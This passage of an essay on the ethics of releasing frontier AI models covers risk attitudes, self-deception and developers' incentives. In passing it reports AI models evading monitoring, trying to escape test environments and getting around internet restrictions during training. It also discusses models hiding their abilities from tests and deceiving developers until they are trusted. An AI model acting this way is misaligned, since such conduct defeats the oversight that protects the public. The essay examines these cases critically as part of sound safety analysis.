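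Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the principle leaves out the harm of denying people a gain. They describe a financial planner who is more cautious than the client. The client is less likely to lose money but also less likely to become rich, and can reasonably complain about the lost opportunity. If Buchak replies that losses matter more than missed gains, she is assuming the risk aversion she needs to justify. The carpool example also makes caution look almost harmless, because the passengers only arrive late.

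This objection is strongest when the same person would get both the gain and the loss, as the planner's client would. A hospital that understands a model's faults and still wants to use it has a similar complaint against an overcautious developer. But a launch may bring most of its gains to customers and much of its harm to strangers who don't share those gains, such as someone who loses their savings to an AI-assisted fraud.

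Clatterbuck and colleagues also argue that developers can't keep their own risk attitudes out of the decision. A developer designing an AI agent, a system that acts for its user with little supervision, could let the agent take as many risks as the user would, or impose a limit. Deferring to users may satisfy more of them, but it may also help a reckless user hurt somebody. The developer has to weigh these possibilities, so its own attitude to risk affects even the decision to defer. The researchers, whose work OpenAI funded, find it very plausible that a well-designed agent should respect the developer's attitude as well as the user's.

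Nobody can decide whether to release a frontier model without some attitude to risk. A developer may reasonably apply its own attitude to its money and reputation, but it doesn't follow that it may apply the same attitude to other people's lives. A regulator would bring its own attitude too, but voters can replace the politicians who appoint it.

### What risks does the public accept?

Buchak's default applies only when the decision-maker doesn't know the attitudes of the people affected, and surveys offer some evidence about them. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% of American adults think AI is developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, in which 55% called slowing AI development a good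 thing and 13% a bad one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a survey from the same month in which very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought it could bring medical breakthroughs and that the United States had to develop it faster than China.

These answers don't reveal people's risk attitudes directly. Someone who says AI is moving too fast may give disasters extra weight or may think they are likely. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, reports that two-thirds of American adults thought advanced AI would probably cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards.

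A survey of 933 Australians is more useful because some of its questions gave probabilities. Michael Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, uses the results to argue for stronger regulation.

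Risk aversion alone can't easily explain that refusal. Bostrom's inequality allows someone who cares only about their own lifespan to accept up to a 33% risk of death for 20 more years of life. That figure falls to 18% if they square the probability of survival, and to about 15% at Buchak's limit. People who refuse 1% must care about something else, such as their children's future or the wrong of gambling with humanity. They may also doubt that the benefits would arrive.

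Noetel also reports that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. In this case, attitude to risk could change the answer. Suppose the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people and a successful launch would end all other deaths, currently about 62 million a year. The first assumption favors waiting, and the second favors launching now. The table compares the expected deaths with the result of squaring the probabilities.

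| | Expected deaths | Risk-weighted deaths, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 400 million | 780 million |
| Wait ten years | about 660 million | about 690 million |

Launching now is better if we maximise expected utility, but waiting is better on the risk-avoidant calculation. If we were less hopeful about what AI can cure, waiting could be better on both.

Clatterbuck and colleagues caution that people's hypothetical choices don't predict their real ones, so a developer shouldn't treat 1% as the public's exact limit. The public also doesn't have a single attitude to risk, since the other half of the Australians did not rule out a 1% risk.

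### Combining different people's attitudes

When people's attitudes to risk differ, someone has to decide how to combine them. Buchak concludes that a group's decision should follow its most risk-averse reasonable members. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew would average the attitudes and give extra weight to cautious people. Mogensen points out that someone must also choose whether to apply an attitude to the group's total welfare or to each person's prospects separately.

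His example has two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who each have a welfare of 5. A coin flip would raise one of them to 11 and reduce the other to 0. Total welfare would rise from 10 to 11 however the coin landed, so someone who looks only at the total would flip it. But if both have r(p) = p², the flip is worth only 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 to each of them, and both would refuse. An AI model would raise the same problem if it were certain to make a country richer but would ruin half of its workers, and no one could predict which half.

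Mogensen argues that respecting people's risk attitudes means looking at the choice from each person's position and leaving the coin alone. But this method fails when a decision affects who will exist. We can't work out what a gamble is worth to someone without knowing how well off they would be in every outcome, and a person has no level of welfare in an outcome where they are never born.

He considers several fixes. Counting only people who are certain to exist leaves out most of the long-run future. He thinks it makes no sense to assign zero welfare to people who never exist. A third method groups outcomes in which the same people exist, but in his example it lowers the value of a gamble from 6.67 to about 4.6 just because one outcome includes an extra person whose life is worth living.

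Risk avoidance can also lead to disturbing conclusions about the far future. Pettigrew argues that humanity's survival is a gamble that might go terribly wrong. In his model, a very risk-avoidant person who wants to maximise total welfare should prefer voluntary human extinction. He takes this as a reason to doubt that kind of reasoning about the future, and Mogensen denies that respect for other people's attitudes to risk supports it.

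Mogensen's objection is serious for anyone who appeals to future generations' attitudes to risk. However, he claims only that no known rule works, not that none could. His objection also leaves Buchak's principle usable for people who are already alive, since they exist whatever a developer does next month. They would be the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered pandemic soon after a launch, and extinction would cut their lives short too.

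### One risk at a time or all of them together

Thoma raises a different problem, which is whether to judge risks case by case or in aggregate. She imagines an automated rescue centre that can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would choose the certain rescue, which seems reasonable. But if the centre faces 100 such independent choices, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always taking the chance saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

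An individual user may face only one risky decision of a given kind, whereas a designer or regulator sets a policy for all of them. Thoma concludes that an artificial agent may need to be risk-averse when it acts for individual users, but should be risk-neutral when it acts for the designer or regulator, because this will almost certainly produce better results overall. Deferring to users can cause more deaths in total, while deferring to the designer or regulator gives companies or governments control over choices that individuals used to make.

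Thoma's argument assumes that the risks are independent. Suppose a regulator approves 100 launches, each with the earlier example's probabilities and values. If failures are independent, the expected total is +4,500 and the chance of an overall loss is about 3%. Even someone who squares probabilities would value the set at more than +3,000. But if all the models share a hidden flaw, so that they succeed or fail together, the regulator faces a 5% chance of a loss 100 times as large as one launch's. The risk-weighted value is then −725, and the regulator gains nothing by considering the launches together.

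Developers can therefore use the aggregate view for small, unconnected errors, such as occasional wrong answers to customers' questions. It is a poor guide when millions of copies of a model share the same fault, and it can't justify a risk of extinction, because no later successes could make up for the loss. Letting each user choose how much risk to accept wouldn't help either, since one customer's settings can't protect a stranger from another customer's attack.

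### Three executives who make the same choice

Outsiders can't tell from a launch what attitude to risk led to it. Suppose the evidence supports the original 5% risk estimate, and three executives approve identical launches. One tolerates the risk, another underestimates it, and the third doesn't care about losses outside the company, which would bear only a tenth of the harm.

| Executive | Believed chance of harm | Harm counted | Risk function | Value of launching |
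|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-tolerant | 5% | 1,000 | r(p) = p | +45 |
| Over-optimistic | 1% | 1,000 | r(p) = p² | +78 |
| Indifferent to outsiders | 5% | 100 | r(p) = p² | +80.5 |

Better evidence would change the over-optimistic executive's decision, and having to pay for all the harm would change the indifferent executive's. Neither would change the risk-tolerant executive's decision, because this executive already uses the right probability and counts everyone's losses. A critic of this executive's launch has to argue that it is wrong to apply an unusually high tolerance for risk to people who don't share it. Buchak's principle supports this argument.

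The indifferent executive may be very cautious in other respects. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose passenger hates being late. The car drives 30 miles an hour over the speed limit to give the passenger the best chance of arriving on time. This is a cautious way to avoid being late, but it is reckless toward everyone else on the road. Similarly, a company may guard carefully against lawsuits and lost customers but ignore harm that it will never have to pay for.

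These differences also affect blame. The risk-tolerant and indifferent executives both know about the danger, so a critic could call either of them reckless if the launch was unjustified. The over-optimistic executive may be merely negligent, unless they underestimated the risk because they avoided the evidence. Outsiders could tell the three apart more easily if developers recorded, before each launch, their estimate of the probability of serious harm, whose losses they had counted and the highest risk they would accept.

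## How can an outsider tell self-deception from well-founded confidence?

An executive who underestimates the danger of a launch may have made an honest mistake or may have avoided the evidence. In "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), the philosopher William Kingdon Clifford described a shipowner who avoided it. The shipowner is about to send emigrants across the ocean in an old, poorly built ship that has often needed repairs. He doubts that it is seaworthy, and the doubts make him unhappy because an overhaul would be expensive. So he reminds himself of all the storms the ship has come through, trusts Providence to protect the families on board, and stops suspecting the builders of dishonesty. By the time the ship leaves port, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance money.

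Clifford considers the shipowner guilty of the deaths. His sincerity doesn't excuse him, since his evidence gave him no right to feel so sure. He became confident by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them. Because he saw no risk, the Model Penal Code would treat him as negligent at most, but Clifford asks how he came to see none.

One objection is that people can't choose what they believe. In *Can Beliefs Be Unethical?*, the philosopher Mark Satta illustrates this by inviting readers to try to believe they are on a sinking ship with Clifford. The usual reply is that people control their beliefs indirectly, through the evidence they look at and the people they consult. The shipowner couldn't decide to feel confident, but he could decide not to call an inspector. An AI developer makes similar choices when it decides which tests to run, how long to run them and who sees the results.

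Clifford partly accepts the objection that the owner's only wrong was sending out the ship, whatever he believed, because even an owner who is certain that his ship is sound can still have it examined. But he adds that nobody who holds a belief, or wants to hold it, can investigate it as fairly as someone in real doubt. This is a serious problem for companies that test their own products.

Clifford's general rule is that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. A frontier AI developer can follow this rule even though its evidence is nearly always insufficient, because the rule governs beliefs and the developer can admit what it doesn't know. A developer that does so isn't deceiving itself, though it may still be wrong to launch while in doubt.

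### Luck and hindsight

Clifford then changes the story so that the ship is sound and makes many safe voyages. In this version the owner "would only have been not found out", and Clifford thinks he is exactly as guilty as before because he had no better reason for his confidence.

Suppose two people drive home drunk and both swerve onto the pavement. One kills a pedestrian, while the other hits no one because the pavement is empty. Most people blame the killer more, although the drivers behaved identically. Philosophers call this moral luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* says it occurs when we can correctly judge someone morally even though much of what we judge them for was beyond their control. Thomas Nagel distinguished four kinds, and the drivers illustrate resultant luck, which is luck in how things turn out.

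Some philosophers believe that, of two equally reckless drivers, the one who kills someone is more blameworthy. Brian Rosebury (1995), in *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"*, argues that luck in outcomes never changes what a person deserves. He considers finding out the facts an inseparable part of moral responsibility, a view close to Clifford's. But an outsider can judge a release without settling this dispute, because both sides agree that the two drivers were reckless and disagree only about whether the death adds to the blame.

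Self-deception is hard to tell from well-founded confidence in practice because knowing how a decision turned out distorts people's judgement of it. In 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to rate a doctor's decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Some were told that the patient survived and others that he died. People rated the decision as worse when he died, even though the doctor had known the same things in both versions.

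The outcome of an AI release doesn't show whether the developer was careful. If 100 developers each accept a 1% risk of an accident for good reasons, at least one of them will probably have one.

Before the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion, some physicists feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. It didn't, and physicists now know that it couldn't have. On Clifford's view, whether the physicists were entitled to go ahead depends on how good their evidence was on the morning of the test, not on the outcome.

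Accounts differ on how certain the Manhattan Project's physicists were that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical physicists, said that his colleague Emil Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible". By other accounts, Enrico Fermi and others kept rechecking the calculations until the day of the test. Konopinski also co-wrote the 1946 report that called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, a doubt that nobody had fully resolved before the test.

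The physicists were still much more careful than the shipowner, because they assigned able people to investigate the doubt. Their mistake, if they made one, was to accept the remaining doubt on everyone else's behalf. There is little sign that they hid it from themselves.

Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. In its technical report, the company wrote that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and acquiring resources on its own, and that the risks needed further research. It released the model anyway, and no catastrophe followed. As with Trinity, we can't infer from the good outcome how large the doubt was beforehand. Unlike the bomb, though, GPT-4 ran on computers from which OpenAI could withdraw it.

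### Evidence of over-optimism

An outsider can ask how often people in similar positions are too confident. In 1999, the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo published an experiment on why so many new businesses fail. In each round, each member of a group of 12 to 16 people privately decided whether to enter a market with room for a fixed number of firms, from two to eight. The entrants who ranked high enough to fit shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. With room for four firms, nine entrants would break even as a group, because five of them would lose $10 each and the other four would share $50. With a tenth entrant, the group would lose $10 overall.

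Chance determined the ranking in some rounds, and skill at puzzles or trivia determined it in others. More people entered when skill mattered. The difference was largest among people who had volunteered after hearing that skill at trivia would affect their earnings. In those sessions, entrants lost money on average in the skill rounds. Many entrants correctly predicted that the market would be overcrowded, but each expected to be among the winners. They overlooked that their competitors had also volunteered because they thought they were good at trivia.

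According to Häggström, OpenAI grew partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI out of distrust of OpenAI. Each company's founders may sincerely think they will handle the technology more responsibly than their rivals, but they can't all be right. Häggström suggests that a "we can handle it" culture is one reason these companies continue despite warnings from their own leaders.

In a similar study in 2007, Don Moore and Daylian Cain found that too many people entered when the quiz was easy and too few when it was hard, so the experiment doesn't show that everyone is overconfident about everything. People noticed that they would struggle with a hard quiz but forgot that everyone else would too. Making frontier models safe is hard, so this finding might lead us to expect humility from developers. A small wager on a quiz also differs greatly from a decision by a company's board.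 The research gives outsiders a reason to check a developer's confidence, but it can't show that any particular developer is deceiving itself.

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. When he asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster, their answers ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher estimates, and management gave the lowest. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could fly a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one.

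Managers had access to the same flights and engineers, so better information can't easily explain a thousandfold difference. NASA officials had even argued that the probability of success must be close to 1 because the shuttle carried people. They were confusing how safe the shuttle needed to be with how safe it was.

NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles. That record fits the engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 risk per flight far better than an estimate of 1 in 100,000. The chance of losing at least two shuttles was about 39% if the engineers were right, and about one in a million if the risk was 1 in 100,000.

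### How warnings become routine

NASA's managers had also watched 24 shuttle flights return safely before the disaster. If the risk was 1 in 100 on each flight, the chance of 24 safe returns in a row was 0.99²⁴, or 79%. At 1 in 100,000 it was almost 100%. An observer undecided between the two estimates should therefore have learned very little from these flights. Clifford's shipowner made the same mistake when he took his ship's past voyages as proof that it would survive the next one.

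The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle's history in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Each booster rocket had rubber rings that sealed its joints against hot gas. The design allowed for no damage to the rings, but engineers found some after the second flight, in 1981. They studied it, concluded that the joint had enough safety margin and kept flying. They found more damage on later flights, and each time they treated a little more of it as normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, a process in which people repeatedly survive a departure from the standard and eventually accept it as the new standard.

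Feynman objected to how NASA had calculated the margin. On one flight, the gas had burned a third of the way through a ring, and NASA called this a safety factor of three. He compared it to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The bridge still stands, but the engineers didn't design the beam to crack, so they don't know what will happen under the next load.

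The night before Challenger's last flight, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching because cold weather might stiffen the O-rings. Their managers overruled them after NASA challenged the evidence. Vaughan found that the managers had largely followed the rules, although many people later assumed they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. Over the years, the managers and engineers had come to accept danger as routine without ever deciding to gamble with lives.

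Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including attempts by models to evade monitoring. Anthropic disclosed that one model had tried to escape its isolated test environment in 1.5% of runs. If a developer accepts the next model because its rate is also about 1.5%, it is treating an earlier warning sign as acceptable. A developer can avoid this by comparing each result with what it originally considered safe, as well as with the previous model.

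A clean record wouldn't offer much reassurance either. If each launch carried a 5% risk of catastrophe, a developer would still have a 54% chance of completing 12 launches without one.

### Robinson and the dispute over iterative deployment

David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches at OpenAI and led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". His central charge, as quoted by Mint, is that the company's approach to safety "starts with unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

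Robinson objects to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing models step by step and correcting problems found in use. Asianet Newsable quotes him as writing that it "guarantees periodic failures", and he thinks these will do more damage as models become more capable. In an extract in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, he calls his former colleagues smart and hard-working and concedes that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". He doesn't accuse them of bad faith, but he believes the company now needs to get things almost perfect the first time. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. As far as he knows, none of the colleagues he met at OpenAI had experience of keeping aeroplanes or reactors safe.

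His main evidence is the July attack on Hugging Face and a later incident in which another model got around restrictions on its internet access during training. Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* reports that the monitoring system in the later incident was supposed to shut the model down automatically but only alerted staff. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* adds that staff stopped the run two and a half hours after the alert.

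An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* said that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Mint reports that OpenAI is also working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. The company has paused training and withheld a model, which a developer with unlimited optimism would not do. But pausing after an incident is compatible with Robinson's description of a company that deals with problems as they arise.

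There is a strong case for iterative deployment, based partly on a claim by a critic, Häggström, who doubts that testing can ever be complete. He says people keep discovering new abilities in frontier models for months after launch. If that is true, a developer that keeps testing in private will still miss problems that the public would find. Releasing a modest model early lets the developer learn about these problems while they are small, and gives banks, schools and software companies time to adapt. A developer that works in secret for years and then releases something far more powerful would give everyone less warning.

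Robinson's comparison with airports also supports the other side. Airlines became safe partly because investigators studied decades of crashes and the industry fixed the faults they found. But this worked because each crash killed a limited number of people, and others could then ground and redesign the aircraft. Robinson worries that an AI system might cause a failure from which nobody can recover. Globes reports that he cites Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board and has warned of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the near future.

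Even for smaller failures, iterative deployment makes the public safer only if developers reduce the chance of failure faster than new models increase the damage. Suppose a developer learns enough from each release to halve the chance of a serious failure, but the next model is capable enough to triple the damage. The expected loss then grows by half with each release, even though the developer is learning as intended, and after five releases it is more than seven times as large.

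The two incidents are better evidence for Robinson's criticism of OpenAI's culture than for his criticism of its releases. One began in an internal test and the other in a training run, so both could have happened even if OpenAI had released neither model.

Part of the dispute is over what "iterative deployment" means. Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions to the essay in his newsletter, thezvi. In one, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote that he regretted helping to popularise the idea. He still thinks developers should learn from experience what they can't learn otherwise, but he objects when they ship flaws they already know about, which speeds up shipping but not learning. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that the method had been a massive success. He argued that if AI is now too dangerous to scale much further, the industry learned this through iterative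 deployment.

Brundage's distinction is useful because outsiders can apply it. If a developer's own pre-launch report describes a serious flaw, the developer can't justify releasing the model with that flaw by saying that only use could have revealed it. The developer needs another defence, such as safeguards that keep the flaw from causing much harm.

### What safety frameworks leave out

Outsiders can't directly inspect a company's culture, which Robinson criticises, but they can read its published policies. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Joe Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examines those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, published the critique as the authors' personal views.

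They argue that a developer should estimate the chance that it has failed to think of a dangerous ability, the chance that its tests have missed one, and the chance that its safeguards won't work. It should then add up the remaining risk and stop if it exceeds the benefits. None of the five companies said how much remaining risk it would accept or described a process for estimating it. The authors compare frontier development to crossing a minefield where most of the companies have a plan for avoiding the mines they can detect but hardly any plan for the rest.

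They also insert words that the companies left out, to show how ordinary wording can imply confidence. For example, where Google DeepMind describes safeguards for models that pose severe risks, they add "we assess to" before "pose". The addition matters because a test can show that a model has an ability, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is absent.

A simple calculation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% suspicion that its model has a dangerous ability, and its tests would detect the ability 80% of the time. If the tests find nothing, the remaining probability is

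(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2%.

If the model can hide its abilities well enough to cut the detection rate to 20%, the probability that it exceeds the developer's threshold is still about 8% after a clean result. A developer that reports only that the model stayed below the threshold hasn't told the public how likely the test was to detect a model above it.

Collman and colleagues reviewed policies published up to March 2025, including a 2023 version of OpenAI's, so some details are out of date. Their complaint about missing probabilities still holds, because Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that developers rely mainly on capability thresholds.

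A developer can reply that it leaves out the number because it doesn't know it, which doesn't suggest overconfidence. Collman and colleagues answer that it should publish a rough estimate and say how uncertain it is, so that others can criticise it. That would be useful, but NASA's estimate of 1 in 100,000 shows that an organisation can also deceive itself with a number. Collman and colleagues don't meet their own standard. They assert that disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence at the current level of understanding, and that nobody should need a detailed risk assessment to see this. Still, a developer that continues despite the uncertainty is assuming that the unmeasured risk is acceptable, and it owes the public a reason for thinking so.

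### What an outsider can check

Clifford's story suggests that an outsider should check whether the developer investigated doubts about its model. When an employee or outside tester raised a concern, did someone with the right skills examine it, and could the answer have changed the launch? Dated records of the concern, the test and the decision would be good evidence. The Manhattan Project's physicists do well by this standard, while Clifford's shipowner fails it. The standard can mislead, because a developer can run hundreds of tests that it expects its model to pass and avoid the one that worries its staff.

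Vaughan's history shows why a developer should set its safety standard before it sees the test results. NASA's engineers repeatedly found damage and then decided how much was acceptable. An outsider can compare the safety framework in force before testing with the developer's stated reasons for launching. A changed standard doesn't prove self-deception, since honest people also revise their rules when they learn something. The direction of the changes is more revealing. If a developer loosens a rule every time a model fails it and never tightens one after a pass, its rules aren't constraining it. A standard set in advance can still be so low or vague that every model meets it.

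Clifford argues that believers can't investigate fairly, which is a reason to ask, as Saunders does, whether someone without a stake could say no. OpenAI's outside evaluators have no veto. According to Wallstreetcn, Christiano sits on the board committee with final authority over safety decisions, so someone who has publicly warned of catastrophe has some formal power over launches. Yet an unused veto is hard to interpret, because the launches may all have been sound or the person holding the veto may have received incomplete information. Independent reviewers can also be too cautious if people blame them for every accident but never for a delayed cure.

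Feynman judged NASA's estimates by comparing them with how often rockets had actually failed. An outsider can similarly ask whether the developer has *scored its past predictions*. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a simple method in 1950, which is to average the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes:

score = average of (forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a developer predicts a 5% chance that users will break each of ten models' safeguards within a month, and they break two. Its score is about 0.18. If it had predicted 20% each time, it would have scored 0.16. The gap is small because ten predictions are few, so a developer needs a long record before its score means much. Even a good record on minor failures may say little about its ability to predict a catastrophe that has never happened.

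At the end of his report, Feynman urged NASA to be honest with the public about the shuttle's risks. That suggests checking whether the developer *published unfavourable evidence*. OpenAI does fairly well here, at least according to Mowshowitz, a harsh critic, who describes the Astra system card, whose writing Robinson led, as "screaming that things are horribly wrong". But developers can end up publishing problems instead of fixing them, and readers may get used to alarming results that appear in every report. Readers also can't see what the developer left out, though some of it may emerge later, when outside testers publish their own results or employees leave.

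*The treatment of dissenters* matters too, since Clifford condemned people who avoid anyone who questions their beliefs. Robinson's complaint wasn't new at OpenAI. In May 2024, Jan Leike quit as head of alignment, saying the company had prioritised "shiny products" over AI safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Journalists then revealed that OpenAI had required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company if they wanted to keep their vested shares. But Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, publicly called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct", which would be surprising if the company punished all dissent.

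Resignations can mislead because the most worried employees are the most likely to leave, and those who stay may know just as much. A lack of resignations can also mislead if employees have signed agreements that keep them quiet. Dismissals are even harder to interpret. OpenAI fired three safety researchers shortly before Robinson's essay appeared. Ynet's *עוד בכיר נוטש את OpenAI ומזהיר* reports that the company said they had shared sensitive information with outsiders. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect secrets, but they can also use secrecy rules to get rid of critics, and the firing alone doesn't show which happened here.

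Clifford also warns against assuming the worst. In another of his stories, campaigners on an island accuse members of a minority religion of stealing children. The campaigners are sincere, but an official inquiry finds the accused innocent, which the campaigners could easily have discovered themselves. Clifford judges them as he judges the shipowner, because they had no right to their belief either.

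## Do developers' incentives push them to release too early?

A developer can judge a model's danger honestly and accurately and still release it too early, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Economists call harm of this kind an external cost. To see how it distorts a decision, take some invented numbers. An early release would earn the developer $2 billion and be worth another $3 billion to its users, but it carries a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The developer would bear only 5% of that harm, perhaps because a loss of $50 billion would bankrupt it. The expected results are:

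developer: $2 billion − 0.01 × $50 billion = +$1.5 billion

society, including the developer: $2 billion + $3 billion − 0.01 × $1,000 billion = −$5 billion

The release benefits the developer at any risk below 4%, but it benefits society only below 0.5%. If the developer had to bear more than 20% of the harm, as stricter liability might require, it would no longer benefit from a release at 1% risk.

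The same numbers show why a developer might cut testing short. Suppose three more months of tests would halve the risk. That would save society $5 billion in expected harm but save the developer only $250 million. A developer that expected to lose $300 million in sales by waiting would have a financial reason to skip the tests, even though society would gain far more from them than the developer would lose.

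Some of the benefits are external too, which can lead a developer to withhold a model that is worth releasing. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured about 2% of the value of their innovations. If a safe model cost $2.5 billion to run and earned $2 billion, its developer would withhold it, even though users would lose $3 billion worth of benefits. Similar considerations may have influenced Anthropic, which in April 2026 was withholding a model called Mythos, citing the danger of misuse. Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security start-up Charlemagne Labs, told Fortune (2026) that he shared the concern but suspected that Anthropic also lacked the computing power to offer such a large model widely. Withholding a model is therefore weak evidence that a company put safety before profit.

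Developers have an incentive to release too early when the expected harm to outsiders exceeds the benefits outsiders receive. In the invented example, outsiders bear $9.5 billion of expected harm and receive $3 billion of benefits.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Releases can come too early even if no developer is greedy. In a 2016 paper, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg imagined scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. The philosophers called this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the member with the most favourable opinion of the action decides for everyone, and that opinion is more likely than the others to be too favourable.

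Suppose five developers have similar models, all of them unsafe, and each developer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. The chance that at least one releases is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

Although each developer is wrong only 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of them releases a dangerous model is about 40%. To bring that chance down to 10%, each developer would have to cut its own error rate to about 2%.

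Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others think, for example by acting only if most of the group would. If the five developers followed a majority vote, the chance of a wrong release would fall to about 0.9%. Even without a vote, a developer that sees several competent rivals holding back similar models should be less confident that its own is safe. The curse also applies to vetoes. If any one of the five could veto a release and each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, they would block 41% of safe models.

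The 41% figure assumes that developers make mistakes independently. They use similar tests and hire from the same small pool of researchers, so they are likely to miss the same dangers. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrong release would be 10%, but a majority vote would do nothing to lower it. Their models also differ, so one developer may be right to release while another is right to wait. The curse matters most for abilities that several developers reach at about the same time.

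### Why leaders go ahead

In the curse, the developer that releases its model thinks the model is safe. Häggström asks why companies continue when their own leaders have described the danger. He rejects the explanation that they don't know about it. In 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". That May, he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

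Häggström offers four other explanations. Leaders may believe that if they don't build the technology, *someone else will*. He quotes Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible", which echoed Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific leader of the Manhattan Project. Leaders may also believe that *humanity needs their company to be first*. Häggström sees this motive in the founding of several laboratories out of distrust of an earlier one. They may feel sure that *they can handle it* and will make the systems safe in time. And they may be responding to *market pressure* and other short-term incentives.

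Häggström admits that speculating about other people's psychology can be uncharitable, and a single remark from 2019 is weak evidence of what drives a company. But he thinks all four motives contribute. He compares the combination of the first and last to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He stresses that explaining behaviour doesn't excuse it. A rival's plans could help to cause a release without justifying it.

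In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written before he joined Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked why sensible people would deploy a system that they had reason to think might seek power against their wishes. Part of his answer is that an untrustworthy system can still be very useful, because it may work well in almost every situation its developer observes. Decision-makers then weigh large, visible benefits against a danger that may never appear.

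Carlsmith identifies several factors that make deployment more likely. Most of the harm from a disaster would fall on others, and competition rewards whoever moves first. As more organisations become able to build dangerous systems, only one of them needs to be incautious for such a system to be deployed. A capable system might also deceive its developers by behaving well until they trust it. Unlike the other factors, deception can mislead even a company with excellent incentives.

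Carlsmith estimated a 65% chance that some such systems would seek power in ways that caused more than $1 trillion of damage, assuming that they became possible, that there were strong incentives to build them, and that trustworthy versions were much harder to make than superficially attractive ones. He offered this as a rough personal estimate. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that releasing too early isn't inevitable, but the company had observed that model's faults, and Carlsmith worries most about faults that stay hidden or seem tolerable.

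### How product teams rank risks

Executives approve launches, but their teams decide which problems to fix first. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams, all of whom had worked on the risks of AI agents that customers or staff use. Each developer filled in a questionnaire about a real product, then ranked five relevant risks and explained the order. Each also mapped the causes and consequences of one risk that the team had tried to reduce, along with the controls against it.

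The developers gave priority to risks that threatened the product's success. Fourteen considered how a risk would affect the quality of the agent's work, 13 whether it would put users off, 12 how badly the product might fail in use, and 11 whether it would break a regulation. Nine considered whether a risk mattered to clients or current business goals. They gave less attention to wider harms, such as job losses. One developer gave low priority to the risk that the agent would exploit its users' trust, because it was "much longer along the road map, not right now".

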